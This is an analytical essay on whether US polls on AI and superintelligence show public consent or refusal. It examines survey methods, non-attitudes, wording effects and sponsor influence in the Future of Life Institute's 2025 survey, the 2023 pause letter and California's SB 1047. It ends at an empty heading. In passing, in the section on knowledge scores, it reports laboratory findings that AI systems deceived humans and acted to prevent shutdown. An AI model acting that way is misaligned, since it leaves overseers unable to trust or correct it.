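# Public opinion polls as evidence of consent or refusal on superintelligence

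## What a poll measures and what consent would require

Public opinion polls on artificial intelligence ask samples of ordinary people how fast the technology should develop, who should control it and, in recent years, whether companies should build its most powerful forms at all. Polls fairly consistently find that nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast. The share was 64% in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), a report from AP-NORC, the polling center that the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC. It was 63% in both Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and results from the polling firm YouGov.

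The companies have kept building, and both their opponents and their defenders claim to know what the public wants. Campaigners who want to stop them say the majorities in polls show that the public has refused, while defenders of the industry point to the millions of people who use its products. Judging between these claims requires knowing what a poll measures and what would count as the public consenting to superintelligence or refusing it.

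Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some surveys call it "superhuman AI". Nobody has built it, so respondents are judging a description, often one sentence long.

### The patient and the surgeon

Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation, and the patient tells her family she dislikes the idea. She has expressed a preference, which binds nobody. She may still sign the consent form because she thinks the alternative is worse. Her signature is consent, an act that authorizes what would otherwise wrong her. If she returns the form unsigned and says no, she has refused. If the surgeon never asked her, she has neither consented nor refused, whatever she feels about surgery, and the surgeon still may not operate.

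A poll is like a relative's report of what a patient said she wanted. A surgeon would be foolish to ignore the report, since it is good evidence of her wishes, but it can't replace her signed consent. For that consent to count, she must understand roughly what the surgeon proposes, be free to refuse, and know that the surgeon will act on her answer. A survey respondent typically gets a line or two of explanation and knows that nothing in particular will follow from the answer.

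The patient decides only about her own body, but a public decides for all its members, including those who disagree, so describing its consent takes two more terms, democratic legitimacy and mandate. A decision has democratic legitimacy when the people subject to it have validly authorized either the decision or the process behind it. Similarly, if the patient gives her daughter power of attorney, the daughter's choice carries authority even if the patient would have chosen differently. A mandate is the narrower claim that the public has directed its representatives to take a particular course, as if the patient had told her daughter to turn down any surgery.

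### From a sample to a percentage

The most careful American polls use a probability panel, a standing group of respondents whom the pollster recruits at random from the population. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes the process behind a July 2026 poll. NORC draws households at random from a list that covers about 97% of American households, then contacts them by mail, email, telephone and in person. For each poll, it draws a new random sample of panel members. About 24.9% of the households join the panel, and 29.7% of the members invited to the poll complete it. The overall response rate is the product of the two, 7.4%.

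The people who remain never match the country exactly, so the pollster weights their answers. If a group makes up a smaller share of the sample than of the population, each member in the sample counts as more than one person. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

SSRS's *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help* defines opt-in samples as online samples that anyone with internet access can join, and warns that bots can join them too. (SSRS sells access to its own probability panel.) Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* bases that finding on a questionnaire given in 2021 to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 adults in all. Pew owns one of the panels it tested. In a separate case, Good Authority's *A viral poll result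 got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* recounts how an opt-in poll seemed to reveal widespread Holocaust denial among young Americans, and how Pew's probability panel then found very little of it. The choice of panel seems to matter much less on the pace of AI, where YouGov's figure, from an opt-in panel, is within a point of the other two.

The margin of error comes from selecting respondents at random. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the 95% margin on a percentage near one half is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of respondents. For AP-NORC's September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, this formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,140) = 0.021, or about ±2.1 points, but Labow reports ±2.9.

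Weighting and sample design account for the gap. If a pollster interviews 100 people and only 20 belong to a group that makes up 40% of the population, each of the 20 must count double and each of the other 80 counts for three quarters. Two fifths of the result then depends on 20 people, so a few unusual answers among them can change it a lot. Survey statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the design effect. The standard formula approximates it as the number of respondents times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. In this example it is 1.25, so the 100 interviews carry about as much information as 80 from a simple random sample. The design effect also includes the effect of deliberate choices, such as sampling some kinds of household more heavily than others. A margin of ±2.9 percentage points implies a design effect of nearly 1.9,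 so AP-NORC's 2,140 interviews carry about as much information as 1,140 from a simple random sample.

A bigger sample can therefore come with a wider margin. In June 2026 AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 3,040 adults and reported a margin of ±2.8 points, while the April poll from AP-NORC (2026), with 2,596 adults, had a margin of ±2.6. Some pollsters make polls easier to compare by publishing the design effect, as Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does (1.68 for 1,330 adults), but others leave it out. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults, and its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the margin as ±2.2 points. That figure matches the simple formula, which ignores weighting. The pollster weighted the sample, so the real margin is almost certainly wider.

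The formula for the margin of sampling error requires each person's chance of being included, which nobody knows for an opt-in sample. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, calls it misleading to report such a margin for these samples, as Langer (2026), a pollster, reminded its national conference.

A margin of error doesn't account for question wording, either. The ±2.9 points measure how much the 64% would vary if AP-NORC put the same question to repeated random samples. A slanted question would bias the results in every sample, however large.

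### Answers from people with no opinion

A poll percentage with a correctly reported margin of error may still mix firm convictions with answers made up on the spot. Political scientists call an answer with no prior opinion behind it a non-attitude. The idea goes back to a 1964 essay by the political scientist Philip Converse, though he introduced the word only in 1970, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*.

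Converse used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. *Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981), a review of the research up to then, explains why Converse did not think people were really changing their minds. The totals hardly moved, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel those in the other almost exactly. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas real changes of mind should accumulate over time.

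Converse proposed instead that, on any given issue, some people have a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. If a share s has a fixed opinion and everyone else tosses a coin, the share who give the same answer twice is s + (1 − s)/2. Setting that equal to 13 in 20 gives s = 30%. Converse could also check the idea against the third interview, in 1960. On his account, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must have been answering at random, so their 1958 answer should not help predict their 1960 one. The data fitted almost perfectly for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, but less closely for the other questions.

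Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson disputed this after reanalyzing the same interviews in the 1970s. They blamed the questions, since a vague question will get inconsistent answers even from someone with a steady view. Smith thought there was substantial support for hidden non-attitudes but doubted the sharp division, and suggested a continuum from no opinion through weak, changeable opinions to firm ones. On either reading, totals can stay the same while individuals' answers change. Three polls of different people that all found 63 or 64% therefore don't show whether any one respondent has a settled view of AI.

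In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati published a more direct test. They asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. According to Smith, 33% took a side anyway. When the question explicitly offered a "no opinion" option, the share with a view fell to about one in ten, a drop that the textbook account *Other problems with polls* also reports. When YouGov later repeated the exercise in Britain, 18% gave an opinion, with 9% on each side (Jones, *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*).

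Many of these people were not answering at random, which is a problem for Converse's model. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about real but very obscure bills, 26 to 31% offered opinions. Smith reconstructs the reasoning many of them used. A respondent who dislikes inflation hears "Monetary Control Act", supposes that it would curb inflation, and so supports the act, which actually dealt with bank regulation. A British study, *Fictitious issues revisited*, likewise found that people try to work out what the question probably means and answer that. It also found that opinions on fictitious issues were more common among people who said they were interested in politics, but less common among those who knew more about it. In the American experiments less educated people answered more often, but Smith's *Educated Don't Knows* shows that this difference disappeared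 once interviewers offered a no-opinion option.

Most people have at least heard of AI, which was not true of the Public Affairs Act. A closer parallel might be the USA Patriot Act, a real law that most Americans knew little about. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* reports experiments in which stated opinions on the Patriot Act varied greatly with simple changes in wording and response options, because respondents searched the question for clues. Opinion on superintelligence is probably more like that case than opinion on the general pace of AI is.

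The pace question also passes a simple check for random guessing. In the Pew Research Center survey, 16% said they were not sure and only 2% said that AI was advancing too slowly. If some respondents had picked at random among "too quickly", "about right" and "too slowly", a third of them would have chosen "too slowly", so they can have made up at most 6% of the sample. The check does not detect people who all guess in the same direction, for instance because the words "artificial intelligence" make them think of layoffs.

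Acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, also pushes answers in one direction. A pollster can check for it by giving one random half of the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose 65% of the first half agree that governments should slow AI down, and 50% of the second half agree that they should not. Then at least 15% would have agreed with both statements. A forced choice, which makes respondents pick between stated alternatives, removes the temptation simply to agree, but the results then depend heavily on which alternatives the pollster writes.

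Ignorance of the facts is weaker evidence of a non-attitude than it looks. Smith gives the example of a free-market conservative who opposes raising the minimum wage without knowing the current rate. This opinion is real and rests on a principle. Someone who has no idea how a machine beyond human control would work may likewise hold a real, principled opinion that no company should build one.

### Four objections to AI polls

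*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cautions that poll results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, and that what people think about AI differs from how they feel about it and how they act. Most doubts about polls on superintelligence come down to four objections, all about whether a percentage reflects a real preference. Even a poll that met all four would leave open whether people consent, because a preference is not itself consent or refusal. A patient can have a firm, well-informed dislike of surgery and still not have refused it.

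| Objection | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording: the majority comes from how the question describes the issue or which answers it offers. | Random halves of one sample get different versions and produce different majorities. | The majority survives opposite phrasings, a no-opinion option and a forced choice. |
| Low salience: people hold the view, but it weighs little in what they think about, vote on or act on. | Few people name AI among the issues that decide their vote, and their behavior runs against their answers. | People vote on the issue, or bear some cost for it. |
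| Instability: the same person would answer differently next month, or after a short argument. | Repeat interviews match little better than coin tosses, or a brief message reverses the majority. | The same people give the same answers months later, including after they hear the other side. |
| Limited understanding: respondents know too little about superintelligence for their answers to be about it. | Answers change substantially once people learn what the proposal involves. | A similar majority remains after people study balanced material and discuss it. |

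## The 2025 Future of Life Institute survey and the demand for public buy-in

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, puts its length at 30 words. The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement had 32,214 signatures when the blogger Zvi explained in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* why he had signed, and CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number above 50,000.

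Signatures show that supporters exist but not how common they are, so the institute released a national poll alongside the letter. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), executive director Anthony Aguirre complains that no AI developer "has been asking humanity if this is OK". He says the institute did ask and that people find it unacceptable, though the poll covered 2,000 American adults rather than people worldwide. The institute also accuses the companies of going ahead without "broad public consent". It is therefore using poll answers as evidence about consent, and has made those answers part of the test for lifting a ban.

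The 30-word statement set no threshold for strong public buy-in and gave no way to measure it. A referendum, an election or a series of favorable polls might each qualify. One of Zvi's readers doubted that any technology from fire to cellphones had ever met such a condition, and suspected it was a pretext for stopping AI forever. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected more to the safety condition. He did not see how research could continue under it, and thought a worldwide prohibition would need a global body with nearly unchecked power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* records their later debate on a motion that repeated both conditions.

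Tegmark has a point, since moral demands usually come before legislation. His reply is less helpful for interpreting a poll, because people who agree that something should stop can disagree about every plan for stopping it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out one such plan, a treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades, at some cost to industry and financial markets. Even the statement's signatories differ about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense".

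### What respondents read and chose

The consulting firm Bryson Gillette ran the survey between September 29 and October 5, 2025. It gave respondents much more explanation than the line or two typical of AI polls. For comparison, Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* describes a question that asked Americans when superintelligence would arrive but did not define the term.

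According to the Future of Life Institute's full results, respondents first read about "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks and pursues complex goals on its own. They later read about "Superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. The examples included scientific discoveries beyond any human researcher, plans that outmaneuver human organizations in business or war, and AI that improves itself. Respondents also learned that Meta and OpenAI intend to build it, and that people disagree about whether anyone should, with proponents promising enormous benefits and critics warning of extreme risks.

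Respondents then rated six possible benefits of superhuman AI as reasons to develop it, and six risks as reasons not to. Between 53% and 67% called each benefit a good reason, and between 61% and 66% said the same of each risk. If the questionnaire followed the order of the published results, respondents gave their overall position only after this exercise. Having just considered human extinction might well have made them cautious, but they had also just considered an end to scarcity and disease, so the lists look fairly balanced. The description they were given is slightly less balanced, because it includes the claim that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, but doesn't mention researchers who doubt it.

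The figures for "normal business processes" are the pollster's total for people who are "bought in", minus the 5% who wanted the greatest speed. About 4% of respondents are in none of these groups.

| Position on development | Pollster's category | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Not bought in | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe | Not bought in | 40% | 34% |
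| Ambiguous | Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | Bought in | 12% | 11% |
| As quickly as possible | Bought in | 5% | 5% |

The same people were much more likely to say "never" about superhuman AI than about expert-level AI. This is mild evidence against non-attitudes, since respondents who ignored the descriptions would have split roughly the same way both times.

The 64% who want a permanent or conditional ban on superhuman AI became the survey's main result. Hardin presents them as agreeing that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety and control, and Zvi takes the figure as 64% agreement with the Statement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* is more careful and reports the 30% and the 34% separately. (The institute donates to Transformer's publisher.) The 30% want a permanent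 ban, which goes further than the Statement. They would presumably prefer a conditional ban to no ban, but they did not choose it. The 34% chose a ban whose condition concerns only safety and control. None of the positions, as the pollster describes them, includes public buy-in, so the survey does not show how many Americans think the public's approval should be required.

Respondents who say superhuman AI should never be built firmly oppose it, while those who want it proven safe first have indicated what might change their minds. If scientists confirmed that it was safe and the whole 34% in this second group then accepted it, they and the 16% already bought in would make up half the public, or about two-thirds with the ambiguous group. So the buy-in condition isn't obviously impossible to meet, though Zvi's reader feared it was. For many respondents, buy-in may depend almost entirely on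 whether the safety condition is met.

### Where the 95% comes from

In the press release, Tegmark gave a much larger figure, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The last line of the table shows that 5% of respondents chose "as quickly as possible", and Tegmark counted everyone else as not wanting a race.

Everyone else includes the 64% who are not bought in, the 16% whose answers were ambiguous, the roughly 4% outside all the groups, and the 11% who want companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. Bryson Gillette itself classes that 11% as bought in. They turned down the fastest option, so they may not want a race in the literal sense, but competing to be first is a large part of how technology companies normally do business. Nearly a third of the people the slogan counts did not take a position against development.

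The ratings of benefits make the slogan look even weaker. Of all respondents, 59% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Even if they included all of the 5% who wanted maximum speed, at least 54% of the sample belonged to Tegmark's 95% and also called international competition a good reason to build it.

Few people choose the most extreme answer on most scales, so subtracting their share from 100 will nearly always produce a large majority. The same arithmetic at the other end of this question shows that 70% of Americans don't want a permanent ban on superhuman AI. That claim is true in the same narrow sense as the claim that 95% don't want superhuman AI as fast as possible. Read fairly, the 5% is still useful evidence that very few Americans want it that fast, even after reading about its benefits.

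Hardin also describes the 5% as the share who support the "current status quo of unregulated development", which adds something respondents did not choose. One could equally call "normal business processes" the status quo, which would put its support at 11%. Another part of the survey asked about "unrestricted development" directly, and 39% of the people who knew least about AI's capabilities supported it. That group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone were nearly 6% of all respondents.

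### Approving several policies at once

The question about unrestricted development was one of a series in which respondents rated different approaches separately, from strong support to strong opposition. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed it. About as many supported rules like those for pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment, and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The share not bought in on superhuman AI was also 64%, but that figure comes from a different question.

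Since 73% and 64% add up to 137%, at least 37% of respondents must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause. A government can't do both at once, but it could pause first and let development resume slowly after proof of safety arrives, and some respondents may have had that in mind. Other combinations are harder to explain. Regulation "like software" ranked third overall, ahead of the pause, so at least 64% supported it, and at least 28% must have supported both it and the pause. Yet companies can generally release ordinary software without first proving that it is safe.

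People who work in AI gave the strangest combination of answers. Among them, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation had the most support of any approach, so at least a few must have supported both. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey questions, probably explains some of this, because the survey asked about each approach separately and each sounds reasonable on its own. Some respondents may also have used "support" to mean only that an approach would be better than what they expected to happen. About half expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards.

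The 64% support for a pause is good evidence that most Americans would not object to one, but it doesn't show that they have decided on one. By the same standard, they would also have decided on slow development, which got more support. Similarly, a patient who says that pills, physiotherapy and waiting six months each sound sensible has told her doctor which treatments she would tolerate, but not which one she wants. A question that makes people choose, such as the one the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked in June 2026 about a ban or safety standards, comes closer to measuring a decision.

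The institute drew two different conclusions from the survey. In its press release it used the results to support a prohibition, but at the end of its summary of the findings it announced "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders" to advance cautiously and responsibly. A mandate has to be for a particular course, and cautious advance is a different course from prohibition. The results support much better the general claim that most Americans want far tighter control of advanced AI than they expect to get.

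Respondents were also willing to leave the decision to others. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, they ranked international scientific organizations and national regulators highest, followed by independent scientific organizations, with the companies fourth. A government may learn more about legitimacy from this ranking than from respondents' views on any one policy, though it is still only a preference.

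### Whether knowledge makes people warier

The institute reports that people who know more about AI are more likely to want strong regulation. If so, that would help answer the objection that the public understands too little for its opinions to count. Bryson Gillette measured knowledge by listing things AI might do and asking whether it can already do them, will be able to within some number of years, or never will. Scores ran up to 16, and the share of respondents not bought in on superhuman AI rose with the score.

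| Correct answers | Share of sample | Not bought in | Ambiguous | Bought in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–16 (high) | 24% | 72% | 13% | 13% |
| 8–11 (moderate) | 61% | 64% | 16% | 15% |
| 0–7 (low) | 15% | 49% | 20% | 23% |

The high and low groups contain only about 480 and 300 people, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap between them. Even with a generous allowance for weighting, the margin of error on that gap is 9 or 10 points.

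The scoring might partly explain the link between knowledge and wariness. Just under half of respondents earned a point for knowing that AI can deceive humans, and fewer earned one for knowing that it can take actions to prevent people from shutting it down. These answers are defensible, since researchers had seen both behaviors in laboratory tests before the survey. But people who believe that AI can do these things are likely to be wary of superhuman AI for that reason. Because the score counts these beliefs as knowledge, the link is partly built in.

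The two items on deception and shutdown can change which group a respondent falls into. Someone who answers ten of the other fourteen items correctly scores 12 and joins the high group if she thinks AI can deceive people and resist shutdown, but scores 10 and stays in the moderate group if she thinks it can do neither. Only people near a cutoff move, although there may be many of them, since 61% of the sample falls within a band of four scores. The two items could plausibly account for much of the 8-point difference between high and moderate scorers. They probably can't account for all of the 23 points between high and low scorers, because two answers can't move anyone from the bottom group to the top one. Scoring everyone on the other fourteen items would show how much of the gap remains.

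Other surveys define knowledge differently. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers (2026) tested it with items about generative AI's errors and "hallucinations", which are false statements presented as fact. In the same survey, 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do. Someone who believes that would have trouble with Bryson Gillette's items on deception and shutdown, even if they knew a lot about hallucinations.

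Careless answering may also have widened the gap. Among low scorers, 51 to 59% called each of the six benefits a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 48 to 52% called each of the six risks a good reason not to. High scorers' ratings varied more, from 53% for expanding human capabilities and consciousness to 79% for potential extinction. People who are unsure, or who are clicking through a long questionnaire, would be expected to give flat ratings like the low scorers'. The scale was also confusing. Respondents were asked whether each risk was a good or a bad reason *not* to develop the technology, and 23% of them called human extinction a bad reason. Some of them surely meant that extinction would be bad. Careless answering lowers knowledge scores and also scatters answers across all the positions on development, so it would make low scorers look less opposed than they are and, if anything,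 make the 64% a little too low.

Age may also explain some of the apparent effect of knowledge. Among high scorers, 47% are 55 or older, while 36% of low scorers are under 35, and people who are not bought in tend to be older too.

The pattern reverses when respondents rate their own knowledge. Among those bought in on superhuman AI, 36% claim advanced or expert knowledge and 42% use AI tools every day. Among those not bought in, 55% say they have no knowledge or only a basic understanding, and 27% have never used an AI tool. Support for unrestricted development was 46% among self-described experts and 39% among daily users, the same as among people with low scores. *General attitudes toward AI*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, reported a similar pattern in a 2018 survey, in which 58% of people with computer science or programming experience supported developing AI, compared with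 29% of those with a high school education or less.

The claim that knowledge makes people warier therefore holds for only one of the two measures of knowledge, and neither measure is obviously better. Self-described experts may overrate themselves, and people who work in AI have a financial interest in its development, but daily users have experience that a quiz about capabilities doesn't measure. Both comparisons are also between different people, so they can't show what a low scorer would think after learning more. Researchers can test that only by informing people and asking them again.

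### Sponsor, sample and margin of error

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, paid for the survey and released it with a petition against superintelligence. The pollster, Bryson Gillette, was founded by a former Obama spokesperson and offers clients public affairs, campaign and advocacy work alongside opinion research, so it is not a disinterested research center either. These interests don't make the answers false, and the questions are more balanced than the sponsorship might suggest. They list benefits at the same length as risks and state explicitly that the issue is controversial. The sponsor's influence is easier to see in how the answers were presented afterwards. The pollster applied the label "not bought in" to a group in which more than half would accept superhuman AI once it is safe, and Tegmark calculated the 95% figure himself.

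The survey report also shows signs of haste. The pollster's executive summary says just under one in ten respondents were bought in on expert-level AI, but its tables give 17%. The institute believed this was the first large public survey specifically about American attitudes to developing such advanced systems. That is doubtful, because in June 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) had asked 2,000 American adults about developing "high-level machine intelligence".

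Surveys by sponsors with less at stake have found broadly similar results. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, researchers at the RAND Corporation, also surveyed 2,000 American adults and found very strong support for monitoring AI. Their finding makes the 73% figure for heavy regulation more believable. It gives less support to the 30% figure for "never", because people can want a technology closely monitored without wanting it banned.

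The sampling is harder to judge. Bryson Gillette reached people online, through text messages and a panel, and states that it selected all respondents randomly. It does not say what it selected them from, which could have been a panel of volunteers. For a poll on AI taken two weeks later, Project Liberty Institute and SSRS explain that they recruited panel members at random, mostly from postal addresses. Without that detail, it is safer to treat the Future of Life Institute's survey as an opt-in sample, for which a margin of sampling error is misleading.

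Even for a random sample, the reported ±2.2 points would be too narrow, because it ignores weighting. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), from a progressive advocacy group, gives almost the same margin, ±2.19, for a sample of the same size. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a more realistic ±4.2 for its 1,007 likely voters, weighted by demographics, past vote and whether they passed attention checks. The simple formula would give ±3.1, so the implied design effect is about 1.85. With the same design effect, the margin for the institute's survey would be about ±3.

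A margin of error of ±3 points would still leave the 64% well above half. A biased sample could cause a larger error, for instance if people worried about AI were more willing to answer a text message about it. But the bias would have to inflate the figure by more than 14 points for the true share to be below half.

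## How wording moved the numbers: the 2023 pause letter and California's SB 1047

Bryson Gillette asked all its respondents the same question about superhuman AI, so its survey can't show how much the wording contributed to the 64%. Polls on two earlier proposals give a better idea of the effect of wording, because pollsters described each proposal in several different ways. The proposals were a six-month pause on some AI development in 2023 and a California AI safety bill in 2024, both much more modest than a ban on superintelligence.

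### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training of the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. On April 3, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support such a pause. Of the respondents, 69% were in favor and 13% were against.

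YouGov's first question about the pause letter mentioned eminent supporters and no opponents. After people complained online, YouGov ran a second poll from April 7 to 11 and randomly gave each of 1,000 respondents one of three versions. The shortest asked only about a six-month pause, which 57% supported and 22% opposed. With the original wording, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it. The third version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research, and 60% supported the pause while 20% opposed it.

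YouGov reasonably concluded that wording had little effect, at least among the versions tested, but the experiment was small. About 333 people saw each version, so two versions had to differ by 7 or 8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. YouGov could easily have missed an effect of 4 or 5 points.

More surprisingly, the original wording got 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second. Wording can't explain that drop, which is larger than any difference among the three versions. The first poll came very soon after the letter. The second left out noncitizens. It also asked about human extinction before asking about the pause, though one might have expected that order to raise support.

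In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) tried a more neutral version of YouGov's question on April 14 for the think tank Rethink Priorities. To reduce demand effects, which arise when respondents give the answer they think the pollster wants, they changed "more than 1,000" technology leaders to "some" and attributed the opposing view to "other technology leaders" instead of unnamed critics. From 2,444 respondents, they estimated that 51% of American adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

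The change to "some" probably explains little of the gap, since YouGov's shortest version mentioned no leaders and still got 57%. The change in who speaks for the other side is a more likely explanation. YouGov's third version cited more than 1,000 experts on one side and anonymous critics on the other, which could sway respondents who defer to experts. Elsey and Moss put technology leaders on both sides. They also offered a neutral answer, which may have attracted some lukewarm supporters. The neutral answer would not explain why opposition was five points higher than in YouGov's third version, but that difference is barely larger than chance would produce.

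Some of the gap may be unrelated to the question. Elsey and Moss recruited people through Prolific, a website where volunteers take surveys for pay, and used a statistical model to estimate how a representative population would have answered. They also repeated, almost word for word, a question Monmouth University had asked in January 2023 about regulating AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Monmouth found 55% in favor, and Elsey and Moss found 70%. If nearly identical questions can produce results 15 points apart, a 9-point gap between different questions is weak evidence about wording.

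In all five results on the pause, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one. Elsey and Moss still worried that some respondents were offering "pseudo-opinions" (non-attitudes). If so, most of them must have leaned the same way whichever version they read. That could easily happen, because a pause sounds cautious and temporary, and none of YouGov's versions mentioned who would enforce it.

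### Four descriptions of one bill

Pollsters could describe State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, more definitely than the pause letter. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the final version would have applied to developers who spent more than $100 million on computing power to train a model, or more than $10 million to modify one. They would have had to write and follow a safety plan, undergo a yearly outside audit, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The state attorney general could have sued once a critical harm had happened or was imminent.

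The bill was stricter before Wiener amended it in mid-August 2024. It would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred, and it would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance. Polls taken before and after the amendments therefore concern slightly different bills.

The main poll results on SB 1047 come from four sources. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). In California, a co-sponsor can be an outside group that formally backs a bill. AIPI, which advocates AI regulation, ran its own polls, and the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the questions and answers from the July poll. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had the firm Bold Decision run a poll. Rosenblatt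 (2024), a partner at the firm, reported the results in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, also agreed on a set of questions with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results.

| Poll in 2024 | What respondents read about the bill | Arguments included | Support | Oppose |
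|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, for a co-sponsor | Companies must test their most powerful systems for catastrophic risks and add reasonable safeguards | None against | 77% | Not reported |
| July, AIPI | Companies must run safety tests and are liable for catastrophic harm if they took no precautions | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| August, for the Chamber of Commerce | A new state agency decides how companies develop AI, and small startups may pay tens of millions in fines | Against only | 28% | 46% |
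| September, Colson and Ball | Developers of large models need safety protocols and audits, a new state board regulates them, and the attorney general can sue | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

The description in the May poll was accurate but incomplete. It mentioned biological weapons and an attack on the power grid, but not the audits, the new state division or anyone's objections, so respondents had little reason to say no. When David Binder Research told them more about the bill's core provisions, support rose to 82%. Another co-sponsor later commissioned a national YouGov poll that used almost the same description and found 78% support. In the same poll, 80% wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Two pollsters with different samples found nearly the same level of support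 using nearly identical descriptions, which suggests that the high figure comes largely from the description.

AIPI presented both sides, though not equally well. Its July question portrayed opponents as accusing the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", which is an insult rather than an argument. The question also described liability only for harm that had already happened, which made the bill sound a little milder than it was at the time.

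The Chamber's question is the hardest to reconcile with the bill. The bill's threshold was $100 million to train one model, which is more than a small startup would spend, and The American Prospect reported that it was higher than the estimated cost of any known model at the time. The bill still included a new state division when Bold Decision did its interviews, but developers would have written their own safety plans, so "orders from state bureaucrats" is at best an exaggeration. The Chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's language on financial penalties. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* also opens by praising AI's potential in medicine and wildfire forecasting, so a pollster could take a flattering question from its language too.

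The new agency doesn't seem to have put people off. In July, when AIPI asked plainly about creating a Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance, 53% were in favor and 13% against. The fines on startups, the threat of lost jobs and the preceding question are more likely causes. In that question, Bold Decision told respondents that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs within five years, more than half the number the state has now.

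Wiener called the Chamber's question a "push poll". In a push poll, a campaign phones large numbers of voters and pretends to survey them in order to spread damaging claims, with no interest in the answers. Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 people and published the results, so its survey was closer to message testing, in which a campaign finds out how people react to its arguments. Lobbyists can legitimately test messages, but it is a mistake to present the results as what voters already think. The 77% has the same problem, since it shows how people react when they hear only the supporters' description. Together the two figures suggest that one-sided messages could put support almost anywhere within a 49-point range.

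Sponsors also influence what the public hears about a poll. The American Prospect found that the Chamber got its result into a Politico newsletter before it published the questions. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, made a similar complaint in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), objecting that Blue Rose Research's survey on AI and affordability was really meant to find rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". Yet AIPI openly aims to press lawmakers to regulate, and its July result was within three points of that of the poll Ball helped design.

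### A mandate for which bill?

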